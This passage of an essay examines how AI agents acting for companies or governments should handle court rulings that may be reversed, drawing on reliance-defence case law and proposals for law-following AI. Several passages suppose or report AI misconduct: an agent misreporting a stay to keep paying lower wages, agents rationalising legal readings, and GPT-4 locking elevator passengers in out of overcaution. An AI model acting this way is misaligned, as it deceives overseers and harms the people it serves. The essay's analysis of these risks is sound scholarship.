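Suppose the payroll agent follows the orders in force correctly. It pays the Louisiana company's workers $16 an hour from Monday to Wednesday and returns to $18 when the stay arrives on Thursday. The company has 100 seasonal workers on eight-hour shifts, so over the three days it pays $4,800 less than the wage rule requires. If the appeals court later reverses Monday's injunction, the workers may be able to claim that money, and perhaps a penalty as well.

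### Why a reversal applies to the past

American courts generally treat a decision about what the law means as a statement of what it always meant. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993). Virginia had taxed the pensions of retired federal employees but exempted those of its own retired employees. After the Court held in 1989 that Michigan could not do this, federal retirees in Virginia sought refunds of the tax they had paid in earlier years. Virginia's highest court refused to apply the 1989 decision to those years. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, all courts must apply that rule in every case still open, including to events before the decision.

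Virginia did not automatically have to refund the tax. The U.S. Supreme Court required the state to offer meaningful relief if the retirees had had no fair chance to contest the tax before paying it, but this relief could be a refund or some other way of removing the discrimination retroactively. A court therefore decides separately whether past conduct was unlawful and what the person responsible must do about it. Most protections for people who relied on an old ruling affect the second decision.

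Mitchell (2018), in *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy*, gives another reason why conduct under a favourable ruling may be unsafe. Mitchell points out that courts cannot delete a statute, although lawyers often say that a court has "struck down" one. A court can decline to enforce a statute and forbid officials to enforce it, but the statute remains law until the legislature repeals it. Mitchell compares an injunction to a president's instruction not to prosecute a certain offence. The next president can withdraw the instruction and prosecute people for what they did while it applied.

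In 1923 the Supreme Court held the District of Columbia's minimum-wage law unconstitutional, and in 1937 it overruled that decision. The Attorney General then advised that the law had remained on the books throughout, so Congress did not have to pass it again.

Mitchell concludes that an official who loses in court can announce that, if a higher court lifts the injunction, the state will seek penalties from everyone who broke the statute in the meantime. Many people would then obey the statute despite the injunction. The threat works best where the law is unsettled, and time limits on prosecution weaken it. Mitchell therefore suggests that legislatures remove those limits and rule out defences based on reliance.

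Yeomans (2023), in *The Enduring Protection of Prospective Relief*, accepts that a court cannot delete a statute but rejects the inference Mitchell draws from this. Yeomans is right that the inference needs another step, because the survival of a statute does not determine whether a court can stop the state from punishing people for acts the court's order protected.

Agency rules may also differ from statutes. Mitchell accepts that the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts formally set aside a rule, a point that *CASA* left open. If the Louisiana court had vacated the $18 rule, the company could argue that there was no rule to break from Monday to Wednesday. That argument could fail, because a higher court might treat the vacatur as an error that never affected what the company owed.

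### Whether an injunction protects what people do under it

In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court came close to deciding whether an injunction protects someone who relied on it before it was lifted. MITE wanted to buy the shares of a company in Illinois, where state law required buyers to register their offers first. On 2 February 1979, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against enforcement of the law. MITE published its offer three days later without registering, and eventually gave up the purchase. Illinois said that it would seek penalties if the courts lifted the injunction. The majority found the Illinois law unconstitutional, so it did not need to decide whether the injunction would have protected MITE.

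Justice Stevens thought the injunction would not protect MITE from later penalties if it was reversed. A preliminary injunction usually covers only the parties and requires only a probability that the applicant will win. This one barred the Illinois Secretary of State from enforcing the law, but did not grant MITE immunity from later enforcement. Stevens also thought judges could not grant such immunity, because nothing in the Constitution or federal statutes lets them grant "dispensation from a valid state law". State courts could still choose to accept the injunction as a defence.

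Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, would have presumed that an injunction permanently protects against penalties for acts done while it is in force, unless its terms provide otherwise. He reasoned that people ask for such orders because they want to act, and that short-term protection is "often only marginally better than no protection at all". He added that his rule would do the state little harm, because the state could still punish everyone who had not obtained an injunction, as well as MITE for anything it did before or after the injunction.

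Yeomans supports Marshall by arguing from the purpose of such lawsuits. Federal courts let people challenge a law before breaking it because the fear of punishment already harms them by making them give up something they may have a right to do. An injunction that still leaves them open to punishment does not remove that fear. Yeomans argues that if courts could offer only this kind of injunction, they could not remedy the harm and would have no basis for hearing the case.

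Yeomans also relies on *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), in which a laundry company challenged state limits on its prices. Each day of charging more could bring a $500 fine, and the company could get a court to review the limits only by breaking them. The Supreme Court told the trial court to block fines that built up during the lawsuit, even if the limits proved lawful, as long as the company had reasonable grounds for contesting them. This is hard to reconcile with Stevens's claim that judges lack this power. But the trial court was to grant the protection in its final judgment, and the Supreme Court did not say that a preliminary injunction provides it automatically.

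The wording of an order can therefore affect who is liable. In 1999 a federal judge in Pennsylvania barred the Attorney General from ever prosecuting anyone under an internet law for what they did while the order was in effect. Mitchell thinks this kind of protection ends when the order does. An agent should still record such language when it finds it. If the order has none, the agent should tell the principal's lawyers, who can ask the judge to add it.

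Neither justice's view would clearly spare the Louisiana company from paying the $4,800. Marshall wrote about penalties imposed by a state, and accepted that the state could still undo the continuing effects of an unlawful act, for example by dismantling a completed takeover. The injunction did not restrain the workers, and they would be asking for wages that the rule had given them.

### Two days in Texas in October 2021

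The Texas abortion law S.B. 8 put Mitchell's ideas into practice. Yeomans describes Mitchell as its purported author. The law took effect on 1 September 2021 and banned abortion once a doctor could detect cardiac activity, at about six weeks. Private citizens enforced it by suing anyone who performed or assisted a banned abortion, for at least $10,000 each time.

Section 171.208 of the Texas Health & Safety Code bars defendants from using the usual defence that they relied on a court decision if a later court has overruled it, even if the decision still stood when they acted. It also bars the defence if the decision does not bind the court hearing the lawsuit. A federal trial judge's opinion is not binding precedent for a Texas state court, so a clinic that relied on one could lose this defence even if nobody ever overturned the opinion.

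On 6 October Judge Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, issued a preliminary injunction against S.B. 8. At least six clinics began to provide or schedule abortions that the law banned, according to ABA Journal's *After appeals court revives Texas abortion law, docs could be liable*. Four of them belonged to Whole Woman's Health. Texas had about two dozen clinics before the law, and many doctors still refused to perform the procedure because they feared legal trouble, according to WTTW's *US Appeals Court Lets Texas Resume Ban on Most Abortions* (2021).

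Pitman had called the clause on reliance "of questionable legality", but that did little to reassure the clinics. Amy Hagstrom Miller, head of Whole Woman's Health, told Texas Public Radio (2021) that the possibility of later lawsuits was one reason some clinics had not reopened. A Planned Parenthood affiliate with seven clinics in southern Texas also held back. Sources there feared lawsuits and worried that patients might get an appointment and then lose it when a higher court intervened, according to the BBC's *Texas abortions resume after court ruling despite legal fears*.

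The Fifth Circuit suspended the injunction on the evening of 8 October, and clinics cancelled the remaining appointments the next day. People had four years to sue over abortions performed while the injunction was in force. A clinic that had performed ten risked paying at least $100,000.

A longer-lasting injunction might not have removed the danger. The law professor David Cohen told the Lincoln Daily News that Pitman's order depended on *Roe v. Wade*, so it could dissolve if the Supreme Court overruled *Roe*, even if it had survived the appeal. The Court overruled *Roe* in June 2022. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the Constitution would prevent states from punishing people for abortions performed before that decision. But he wrote only for himself, and he cited a case about a criminal law that a court had unexpectedly broadened. A clinic that acted during a two-day injunction, knowing that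 Texas was appealing, would have a weaker argument that it could not have expected liability.

An AI agent that booked appointments for a Texas clinic would have been correct on 7 October to report that an injunction blocked enforcement. But reopening the calendar on that basis alone would have exposed the doctors to a risk they had not agreed to take. The agent should have checked the statute for any clause about relying on a ruling that is later reversed, and let the clinic decide whether to reopen.

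### Reliance as a defence to a criminal charge

Ignorance of the law is usually no excuse, but many American states make an exception for people who followed an official statement that turned out to be wrong. Section 2.04(3) of the Model Penal Code, an influential draft code from the American Law Institute, contains a common version of this exception. It protects someone who reasonably believed that conduct was not an offence because of a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or an official interpretation by the body responsible for the law. It does not list a private lawyer's opinion, and it would not cover an AI agent's own reading of a statute.

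States differ on which courts' rulings a person can rely on. According to Mitchell, Louisiana accepts only a final judgment from a court of last resort, while Illinois and Missouri also accept rulings from intermediate appeals courts. A preliminary injunction from a trial judge would not qualify in any of the three. The Code's wording may also exclude a person who knows that a statute forbids something but thinks the statute unconstitutional, because that person may not "believe" that the conduct is no offence.

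No general federal statute covers reliance on a ruling that is later reversed, so the courts have developed protections case by case. The clearest comes from the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Albertini* (1987). James Albertini had been convicted of protesting on a military base, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the conviction on First Amendment grounds. He protested again before the Supreme Court overturned that decision, and prosecutors charged him over leaflets he handed out at the gate of the Pearl Harbor naval base. The Ninth Circuit held that a person with the latest controlling opinion in his favour could rely on it until a higher court reversed it. The judges added "or at least until the Supreme Court has granted certiorari", as the Ninth Circuit recalled in a 1991 case, so the protection might end earlier, when the Supreme Court agrees to hear the case.

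Albertini relied on a ruling about himself, but the defendant in *United States v. Rodgers* (1984) relied on an old Eighth Circuit decision in someone else's case. He was accused of lying to federal agents, and that decision had read the statute too narrowly to cover him. Other circuits disagreed with it. The Supreme Court let the prosecution proceed, reasoning that the split had made it foreseeable that the Court would step in. Local precedent therefore gives an agent less protection from prosecution than it seems to when other circuits disagree.

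A trial court's ruling gives even weaker support to someone who relies on it. Harold Ostrosky fished commercially in Alaska without the permit that state law required. A trial judge found the permit law unconstitutional in his case, and the state appealed. Ostrosky kept fishing, the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, and the state prosecuted him for fishing in the meantime. Alaska's Court of Appeals held in 1985 that he could argue that he had relied on the trial judge's ruling, but that he had to prove his reliance was reasonable. He failed, and the Ninth Circuit left his conviction in place in 1990. Because he knew about the state's appeal, he could not easily argue that he had thought the question was settled.

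In some older cases, courts were more lenient toward people who acted under a trial court's order. In *United States v. Mancuso* (1943), a man ignored notices to report for military service while a judge's order suspended them. The Third Circuit threw out his conviction, reasoning that a party to a lawsuit is not "required to know more law than the judge". Unlike Ostrosky, Mancuso had an order that suspended the duty he was accused of neglecting.

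The Supreme Court has also protected police officers who follow precedent. Officers in Alabama arrested Willie Davis, a passenger in a car, then searched the car and found a gun. Eleventh Circuit precedent allowed the search, but the Supreme Court later held in another case that such searches were unconstitutional. In *Davis v. United States* (2011), the Court accepted that the new rule applied to Davis's search but still let prosecutors use the gun, because the officers had reasonably relied on binding appellate precedent and excluding the evidence would not deter misconduct. The decision concerns evidence in criminal trials and does not excuse a private company that relied on such precedent.

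These cases suggest that an agent estimating the risk of prosecution should treat a final ruling from a high court as better protection than a trial judge's preliminary order, and a ruling in the principal's own case as better protection than one in someone else's. The defence is weaker if the principal knew of an appeal or a circuit split. An agent that monitors dockets will normally find both, so its principal can seldom claim not to have known.

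### Reliance as a defence to a claim for money

Mitchell's claim that mistakes of law never excuse civil liability is roughly correct as a default rule, but legislatures have written exceptions that depend heavily on whose statement the person followed.

The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal wage statute, has two such exceptions. Under the first, an employer owes nothing if it proves that it acted in good faith on a written ruling or interpretation from the head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, even if a court later finds the interpretation wrong. Relying on a court decision instead does not qualify. The second exception covers only the extra damages, equal to the unpaid wages, that the Act normally adds. A judge may reduce or cancel these damages if the employer acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was complying. A court ruling can supply those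 grounds, but the employer still has to pay the unpaid wages.

If that Act governed the payroll dispute and the courts upheld the $18 rule, the Louisiana company's three days of paying $16 could have the following consequences.

| What the company relied on | Unpaid wages owed | Extra damages |
|---|---|---|
| A written interpretation from the head of the Wage and Hour Division that allowed $16 | None | None |
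| Monday's injunction, and the judge accepts its good faith | $4,800 | None or a reduced amount |
| Monday's injunction, and the judge rejects its good faith | $4,800 | $4,800 |

The workers could also recover their legal fees in the last two cases, and the fees might exceed the wages. The company would therefore benefit a good deal from the department's written confirmation that the company could pay $16 while the injunction lasted. The agent can draft the request on Monday evening, but it should not treat silence from the department as agreement.

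Lending law also protects those who rely on statements from regulators. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a lender is not liable for following a rule or interpretation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in good faith, even if a court later rejects it. Debt collectors have similar protection when they follow the bureau's advisory opinions. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), a law firm that collected debts argued that it had made an honest mistake about a point on which courts disagreed. The Supreme Court held that the debt collection statute's defence for honest errors did not cover mistakes about what the statute meant.

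Some statutes do protect reliance on court rulings. Under section 213.011 of the Texas Labor Code, the state has to waive penalties and interest if an employer reasonably relied on a ruling, not yet reversed, that certain work is not employment under state unemployment law. An agent that assumed the federal approach applied everywhere would miss this protection, so it needs to check the statute behind each claim.

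Courts have occasionally created their own defence. Mark Janus, an Illinois state employee, had to pay fees to a union he had not joined. A 1977 Supreme Court precedent allowed this until the Court overruled it in Janus's case in 2018. Janus then asked for the past fees back. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2019), the Seventh Circuit refused because the union had relied in good faith on a state statute and on Supreme Court precedent. Yeomans notes that every other federal appeals court to consider such a claim reached the same result.

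Several justices had criticised the 1977 precedent for years, but the Seventh Circuit did not expect the union to act on those warnings. This is more generous than *Rodgers*, where disagreement between the circuits was enough to defeat a claim of reliance. The difference is probably that the union relied on a higher authority, the Supreme Court, which had told lower courts to obey its precedents until it overruled them. A company that relied on a three-day-old injunction from one trial judge could not expect the same treatment.

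### Losses from obeying a ruling that was wrong

A principal can also lose money by complying with a ruling. W.R. Grace had promised a union at its Mississippi factory that it would lay workers off in order of seniority. It later made an agreement with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that protected women's share of the jobs. A trial judge held that this agreement prevailed over the union contract. The company laid off men whom the contract would have protected, and the Fifth Circuit then reversed the judge.

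An arbitrator awarded back pay to some of the men, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the award in *W.R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759* (1983). The company argued that it had obeyed a court. The justices accepted that it had faced a dilemma, since ignoring the judge would have risked contempt, but said the company had created it by making two conflicting promises. The trial judge had decided whom the company should lay off, but not who would bear the cost.

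An agent that schedules layoffs under a similar order should still follow it. It should also look for contracts that the order will force the company to break, and report how much the company might owe under each. Under the Court's reasoning, a company might avoid liability if it made only one promise and broke it because a judge ordered it to, especially if the contract excuses delays or failures caused by court orders.

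The usual protection against a mistaken preliminary injunction is a bond. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c) requires the party seeking the injunction to provide security for the other side's costs and damages if the order proves wrongful. The federal government is exempt from this requirement. In *MITE*, Stevens described the bond as the applicant's warranty that the law will support the injunction.

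Bonds often cover only part of the loss. Suppose a preliminary injunction stops the Oregon company from deducting $5 a week for uniforms from each of its 100 workers. The order lasts 30 weeks and costs the company $15,000 before an appeals court reverses it. If the workers posted a $10,000 bond, the company can normally recover no more than that, and it must prove its loss. If the judge required no bond, the company can usually recover nothing, as the Supreme Court noted in *W.R. Grace*. The agent can keep a running total of the loss, which the company's lawyers can use to ask for a larger bond while the injunction is in force.

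Money that a party gained through a mistaken order is easier to recover. The claim, called restitution, is meant to return a benefit whether or not anyone behaved badly. In *Arkadelphia Milling Co. v. St. Louis Southwestern Railway* (1919), railways had obtained an injunction against freight rates set by Arkansas and charged their customers more than those rates. After the Supreme Court upheld the state's rates, the railways had to refund the difference.

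Like the railways, the Louisiana company went to court, won an order against a regulated price, and kept money that the regulation would have given to others. Its workers could use *Arkadelphia* to argue that it should pay them the $4,800. A company that had overpaid its workers would find it much harder to get the money back. If an order made it pay $18 and a higher court later approved $16, it might have a claim to the extra $2, but many workers would have spent it. State laws also often restrict deductions from wages, so an agent should never take the money out of the next payroll without a lawyer's approval.

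### Whose good faith counts when an agent made the choice

Most of these defences depend on good faith, reasonable belief or reliance. Their drafters assumed that a person had read a ruling and decided to follow it. If the payroll agent read Monday's order at six in the evening and cut wages at seven, the company's staff may not have known about the ruling until the next day. No court has decided whether the company could then say that it had relied on the order.

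Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, a company is generally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. O'Keefe and colleagues describe proposals to extend the doctrine to AI agents, which would make the principal liable for the agent's wrongs. According to Lawfare, some participants in the 2025 workshop on law-following AI thought that this doctrine, or the closely related law on corporations, would give private companies adequate incentives. But a company held liable for its agent's actions will also want credit for the agent's care. It would be odd for the law to attribute the wage cut to the company but not the agent's reading of the court order.

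In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis addresses the same problem in cases of corporate wrongdoing. Corporations usually get their legal state of mind from their employees, Diamantis observes, so a corporation that replaces employees with algorithms could escape liability for offences that require intent or knowledge. Diamantis proposes treating some algorithms as part of the corporation's own mind. Applied to reliance, this idea would let the company claim that it relied on what its payroll agent had read, but the company would also be treated as knowing any information the agent had about the appeal.

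In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should judge the people and companies that use AI by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care to reduce risk. Courts would then not need to look for intentions in the software. However, several reliance defences expressly require actual good faith, so a court could not apply a purely objective test to them without rewriting the statute.

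The developer's state of mind has mattered in at least one case. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered automated trades in which B2C2's software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price, a defence that depended on what the seller had known. The majority looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software had known, since the program did only what he had told it to do. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades.

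The majority's approach fits a modern AI agent badly because the developer of the payroll agent's model may have finished training it a year before the Louisiana ruling and know nothing about warehouse wages. The developer's conduct matters more for its own liability. If it knew that its product regularly missed stays but failed to warn customers, the Louisiana company might have a claim against it. Even then, the workers could still demand their wages from the company.

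A sensible test would examine both the agent's reading of the ruling and the principal's honesty. A court can judge the reading objectively by asking whether a competent payroll manager with the same documents could reasonably have concluded that $16 was lawful. The Supreme Court did something similar in *Davis*, where it did not need to know what the officers privately thought about the precedent. The honesty test would apply to the people involved, so if a manager told the agent to search for any ruling that might justify a lower wage and ignore the rest, the company should lose the defence even if the agent found a good one.

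Suppose instead that the agent reads a headline saying a judge has "killed" the wage rule and starts paying $16 in Oregon. The Oregon manager may have acted honestly and still have no defence, because nobody could reasonably read the order itself as covering Oregon. An objective test also prevents a company from excusing a bad reading by saying that the agent was sincere, which would be very hard to check.

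Courts would then have to decide how competent the imagined reader should be. A human manager who learned of Thursday's stay on Friday morning might seem reasonable, but an agent that can check the docket every few minutes would look careless if it paid the wrong wage on Thursday evening. Holding agents to the higher standard would be fair where checking takes little effort. But it might discourage some companies from buying careful agents if employers with slower systems could more easily plead ignorance.

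The Lawfare report also describes a "responsibility gap", in which an AI system behaves much worse than the person who gave it an innocent instruction. For example, the Louisiana company asked only for the lowest lawful wage. If the agent misreports a stay so that it can keep paying $16, its conduct would count as fraud in a human, even though the managers may have acted honestly. The company should still owe the wages, but a criminal conviction would be hard to justify unless managers had ignored signs that the agent did such things.

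### Records that would show reliance

A company usually has to prove that it relied on the ruling at the time, not just that a helpful ruling existed. If the Louisiana company had already decided the previous Friday to pay $16, it could not use Monday's injunction to explain the decision. The agent should therefore save the order, the current docket and the exact passage it relied on before it changes the wage. It should also record any appeal or contrary ruling it found and who, if anyone, approved the change.

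The company's instructions to the agent belong in the same file, because they are the best evidence of the managers' own good faith. An explanation that the agent writes months later, after someone has sued, is much weaker evidence. A language model can produce a plausible legal justification for almost any choice, including one it made for a different reason, so a judge would have little cause to trust the explanation without records from the day of the decision.

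Honest records can also hurt the company. If the log shows that the agent warned of a likely reversal and a manager told it to stop mentioning the risk, the workers' lawyers will probably ask for the log and use it. A company that deletes such entries after it expects a lawsuit risks penalties for destroying evidence. It should keep the records for as long as anyone can bring a claim or charge, which is normally two years for federal wage claims, three if the violation was wilful, and five for most federal crimes.

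## Choosing a rule of conduct for the agent

Whoever sets up the payroll agent has to decide in advance how the agent should treat a ruling that may not last. Under a current-order rule, the agent follows the rulings in force at the time. Under a forecast rule, it acts on its prediction of how the courts will finally decide. Under a strictest-ruling rule, it does only what every live ruling would allow. Under a pause-and-ask rule, it holds the disputed action, or takes only reversible steps, and refers the choice to a responsible human.

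Suppose again that specialists expect the Supreme Court to uphold the $18 wage rule eventually. The agent would then pay the following wages.

| Rule of conduct | Louisiana, Monday evening | Louisiana, Thursday evening | Oregon, both evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-order | $16 | $18 | $18 |
| Forecast | $18 | $18 | $18 |
| Strictest-ruling | $18 | $18 | $18 |
| Pause-and-ask | $18 until a manager answers | $18 | $18 |

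The rules of conduct give different results only for Monday evening in Louisiana, where the difference for 100 workers on eight-hour shifts is $1,600. The forecast rule looks cautious here only because the forecast happens to favour the workers. If specialists expected the Supreme Court to reject the wage rule, an agent using forecasts would pay $16 an hour in Oregon too, where no court has lifted the wage rule.

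### Acting on the orders in force

To apply the current-order rule, the agent needs the text of each order, its scope and its status when the agent acts. If no order covers the principal, the agent falls back on the statute, the regulation and any binding precedent. Because the agent doesn't need to decide which judge is right, two agents with the same documents should reach the same answer, and an auditor can check it later.

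The best argument for the rule is that judges have often already considered what should happen during the appeal. When a court decides whether to grant a stay pending appeal, it weighs the harm to each side as well as the likely result. An agent that ignored the stay because it expected a different final ruling would be redoing the court's assessment without hearing from the parties.

The rule can fail when the order in force is wrong, as happened in *Bowles v. Russell* (2007). Keith Bowles, a prisoner in Ohio, had missed the deadline to appeal a federal judge's refusal to free him. The judge reopened the time for an appeal and gave him until 27 February 2004, but the statute allowed only 14 days, which ended on 24 February. Bowles filed on 26 February. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that he was too late, because a judge cannot extend a deadline that Congress has set. A filing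 agent that looked only at the order would have made the same mistake. Counting the days under the statute as well would have led it to file by 24 February, which would have met both deadlines.

Following the order in force can also fail when that order is valid but short-lived. Suppose a trial judge cancels the protected status of an old theatre on Monday. The owner's AI agent sends in a demolition crew at seven on Tuesday morning, and the appeals court suspends the ruling at noon. The agent has followed every order in force, but the appeal can no longer save the building. The agent could have waited, because the ruling only permitted the demolition, whereas it would have had to obey an order forbidding it. The agent should therefore obey a prohibition immediately, but check with the owner before using a new permission to do something irreversible.

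### Predicting the final decision

An agent using the forecast rule needs to estimate how strong each side's arguments are, which judges will hear them and whether a higher court will step in. It then acts as if the most likely final decision had already been issued. In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss prediction as one way for a law-following agent to decide what the law requires. They first consider letting the agent rely on its own legal reasoning, but worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and unsettle the legal order by acting on them. Predicting how a court would decide seems more appealing to them because it ties the agent to a human institution with authority to resolve legal disputes.

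The idea goes back to an 1897 lecture by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who called a legal duty "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make people suffer if they do or omit certain things. Holmes asked his audience to view the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart later objected that this cannot describe how judges use law. A judge looks to a statute for a reason to decide one way, and judges cannot find that reason by predicting their own decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues note that acting on predictions may still be sensible under uncertainty, even if Holmes was wrong about what law is.

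Holmes's bad man is a poor model for an AI agent, though. If the agent predicted only whether its principal would be punished, it could treat a low chance of getting caught as a reason to go ahead. It would then behave like the "AI henchman" that the law-following proposal is meant to prevent. The agent should instead predict what a court would decide if someone brought the case and the judge knew the facts. O'Keefe and colleagues also say that the agent must not count on bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, illegally hiding evidence, committing perjury or persuading the President to grant a pardon. These might change a case's outcome, but they don't affect whether the conduct was legal.

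Federal judges already make limited predictions of this kind. When people from different states sue each other in federal court, the judge often has to apply state law. If the state's courts have not settled a point, the judge makes an "Erie guess", named after a 1938 case, about how the state's highest court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the law professor Stephen Sachs's observation that a judge could not properly base such a guess on the swing justice being easily bribed. Most states also let a federal court send the question to their highest court instead of guessing. Unlike an agent's guess, a judge's guess binds the parties to the case.

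Tax law may be a closer model, because it lets people act on an uncertain legal forecast. An American taxpayer who takes a doubtful legal position and loses still owes the tax and interest, but can usually avoid a penalty if the position had "substantial authority", which tax advisers often take to mean roughly a 40 per cent chance of winning. A weaker position can also avoid the penalty if the taxpayer discloses it on the return. Treasury regulations forbid taxpayers to count the chance that nobody will audit them, much as O'Keefe and colleagues rule out bribery and pardons.

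Prediction is less useful when no court is likely to hear the question. If a statute requires a department to notify Congress before moving money between programmes, but nobody has standing to sue, an agent that predicted only actual rulings would conclude that the department could ignore the statute. It could instead predict how a court would rule if someone could sue, but it might have few past decisions to learn from. O'Keefe and colleagues regard such rules, many of which bind the executive branch, as perhaps the most important practical limit of the predictive approach.

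A government agent could follow the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel on these questions, since that office usually holds the President's delegated power to interpret the law for the executive branch. But the office's lawyers work for the President, so their opinions are a weak check on illegal orders from the top of the executive branch, and such orders are the main reason for wanting law-following agents in government. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether requiring these agents to reject an official interpretation would intrude on the President's authority.

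Even when a case reaches a court, the outcome may be unpredictable. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares how judges extend precedents with how AI models extend patterns in their training data. Caputo writes that when precedent supports several answers equally well, judges choose between them by considering justice, policy or principle. The agent then has to predict the values of particular judges, and an appeals court may not name the panel until shortly before the argument. Until then, the agent's best forecast may be close to 50%, which is too uncertain to justify cutting anyone's wages.

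### What a pending appeal changes

When a ruling is under appeal, "how a court would decide" could refer to several courts. Suppose the payroll agent thinks a Fifth Circuit panel is 30 per cent likely to uphold the $18 rule, because the court's old opinion favours employers. It thinks the Supreme Court would be 80 per cent likely to uphold the rule if it heard the case. The agent would then pay $16 if it went by the Fifth Circuit's likely decision and $18 if it went by the Supreme Court's.

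To predict the final result, it also needs the chance that the Supreme Court takes the case. If this is 50 per cent whichever side wins in the Fifth Circuit, the chance that the wage rule survives is:

(0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.55

If the chance that the Supreme Court takes the case is only 25 per cent, the result is:

(0.75 × 0.3) + (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.425

The wage would therefore drop from $18 to $16 because of a change in one number that is unrelated to the merits of the wage rule and hard for even specialists to estimate.

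Which court's decisions the agent should predict depends on what the principal has to decide. A manager planning Thursday's payroll needs to know whether the appeals court is about to grant a stay. The company's accountant, deciding how much to set aside for back pay, needs to know which courts could hear the workers' claims and what precedent will bind those courts when they do. The agent can't use either forecast to determine which wage is lawful on Monday evening.

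A forecast should not justify breaking an order in force against the principal, even if the agent is almost certain that a higher court will reverse it. This follows from *Walker*. Holmes's theory leads to the same conclusion, because a full prediction of what the courts will do must include punishment for contempt, which can survive reversal. An agent trying to finish its task also has an incentive to find a forecast that lets it do so, and O'Keefe and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation. If the order is doing serious harm, the principal's lawyers can ask for an emergency stay.

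A forecast can still justify doing more than an order requires. The Louisiana company could pay $18 despite Monday's injunction because its agent expects the wage rule to survive.

The answer is less clear when the principal wants to challenge a statute or regulation that no court has blocked. O'Keefe and colleagues think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop, and many important rulings came about because someone openly broke a rule to test it. But a test case exposes the principal to penalties and draws other people into a lawsuit. Managers and their lawyers should decide whether to bring one, and they can often sue for a declaration of their rights instead. An agent should not start a test case on its own, for example by quietly paying $16 in Oregon.

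### Following the strictest ruling

Under the strictest-ruling rule, the agent collects every ruling on the point that no court has vacated or overruled, and does only what all of them allow. It does not have to estimate anyone's chances. The rule also protects the principal well against a reversal, often at a cost the principal knows in advance, such as the $96,000 a season that the firm in two circuits would spend on paying $18 everywhere. The rule is usually the obvious choice for filing deadlines, because if two courts count the days differently, the agent can file by the earlier date.

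The rule doesn't work when one ruling requires what another forbids. The Food and Drug Administration would have faced this conflict with the two mifepristone orders of April 2023 if the Supreme Court had not suspended one of them.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes the irreconcilability canon as one model for AI rules. Under this canon, a court gives effect to neither of two provisions that were adopted at the same time and truly contradict each other. The canon does not work for court orders, because each order binds until a court lifts it. An agent that treated both mifepristone orders as void would have risked putting the agency in contempt of two courts.

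Refusing to act can also break a legal duty, for example in emergency medicine. A 1986 federal statute requires hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to offer stabilising treatment in emergencies. On 23 August 2022, a federal judge in Texas blocked federal guidance under which this treatment could include an abortion banned by state law. The next day, a federal judge in Idaho read the statute the opposite way and barred the state from punishing doctors for such treatment.

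Suppose an AI agent had arranged transfers for an Idaho hospital. Under the strictest-ruling rule, it would have taken the Texas decision into account and sent some patients out of state. But under the Idaho judge's reading, the hospital would have broken federal law by failing to treat them.

The delay could also have injured a patient. The Supreme Court suspended the Idaho injunction in January 2024 and restored it in June. Justice Kagan wrote in *Moyle v. United States* (2024) that in the meantime the state's largest emergency provider had airlifted pregnant women out of Idaho about every other week, compared with once in all of the previous year.

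Before treating refusal as the safe choice, the agent should check whether the principal owes anyone the service. The rule is most useful when the principal is always free to do more than a duty requires, such as paying above a minimum wage or acting before a deadline.

### Pausing and asking

An agent that follows the pause-and-ask rule has to know which actions it can undo, when each deadline falls, and who can answer its question in time. The best argument for the rule is that humans have options the agent lacks. A lawyer can ask the judge to clarify an order or seek a stay, and a manager can accept a financial risk on the company's behalf. Asking also leaves the decision to the person who will be responsible for the result.

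But pausing can also harm people. In one conversation, He and colleagues asked GPT-4 to act as an elevator operator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A passenger told it that the government had ordered everyone to stay where they were because of a deadly virus. When a couple then got in and asked for the lobby, the model stopped the elevator and locked them inside for their own safety, acting on a rumour about an official order.

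Delays in public benefits can do more lasting harm. Suppose a state uses an AI agent to decide applications for emergency food aid, and the law requires a decision within seven days. A new federal rule excludes some students, but a judge has ordered officials not to apply it in that state, and the government has appealed. A student with a young child applies for aid worth $14 a day. The agent holds her application because the ruling might be reversed, and the supervisor who should review it is on leave. By the time the supervisor answers, 20 days after the deadline, the student has gone without $280 in aid.

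The state can pay her the $280 later, but this will not replace the meals she and her child missed. The agent also missed the seven-day deadline, and by waiting for the appeal it applied the excluded-students rule to her while a court order forbade this. It should have approved the aid under the injunction and flagged the file for review. It should also have warned her that the state might ask for the money back if the injunction was reversed, so she could decide whether to accept the aid.

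Pausing can also cause someone to lose a legal right permanently. An American taxpayer normally has three years from filing a return to claim a refund. If an agent waits longer than that for the courts to decide whether a tax is lawful, its client may lose the refund even if the courts later reject the tax. The client can avoid this by filing a protective claim, which preserves the right to a refund while the litigation continues. The agent can draft the claim and ask the client to approve it well before the deadline.

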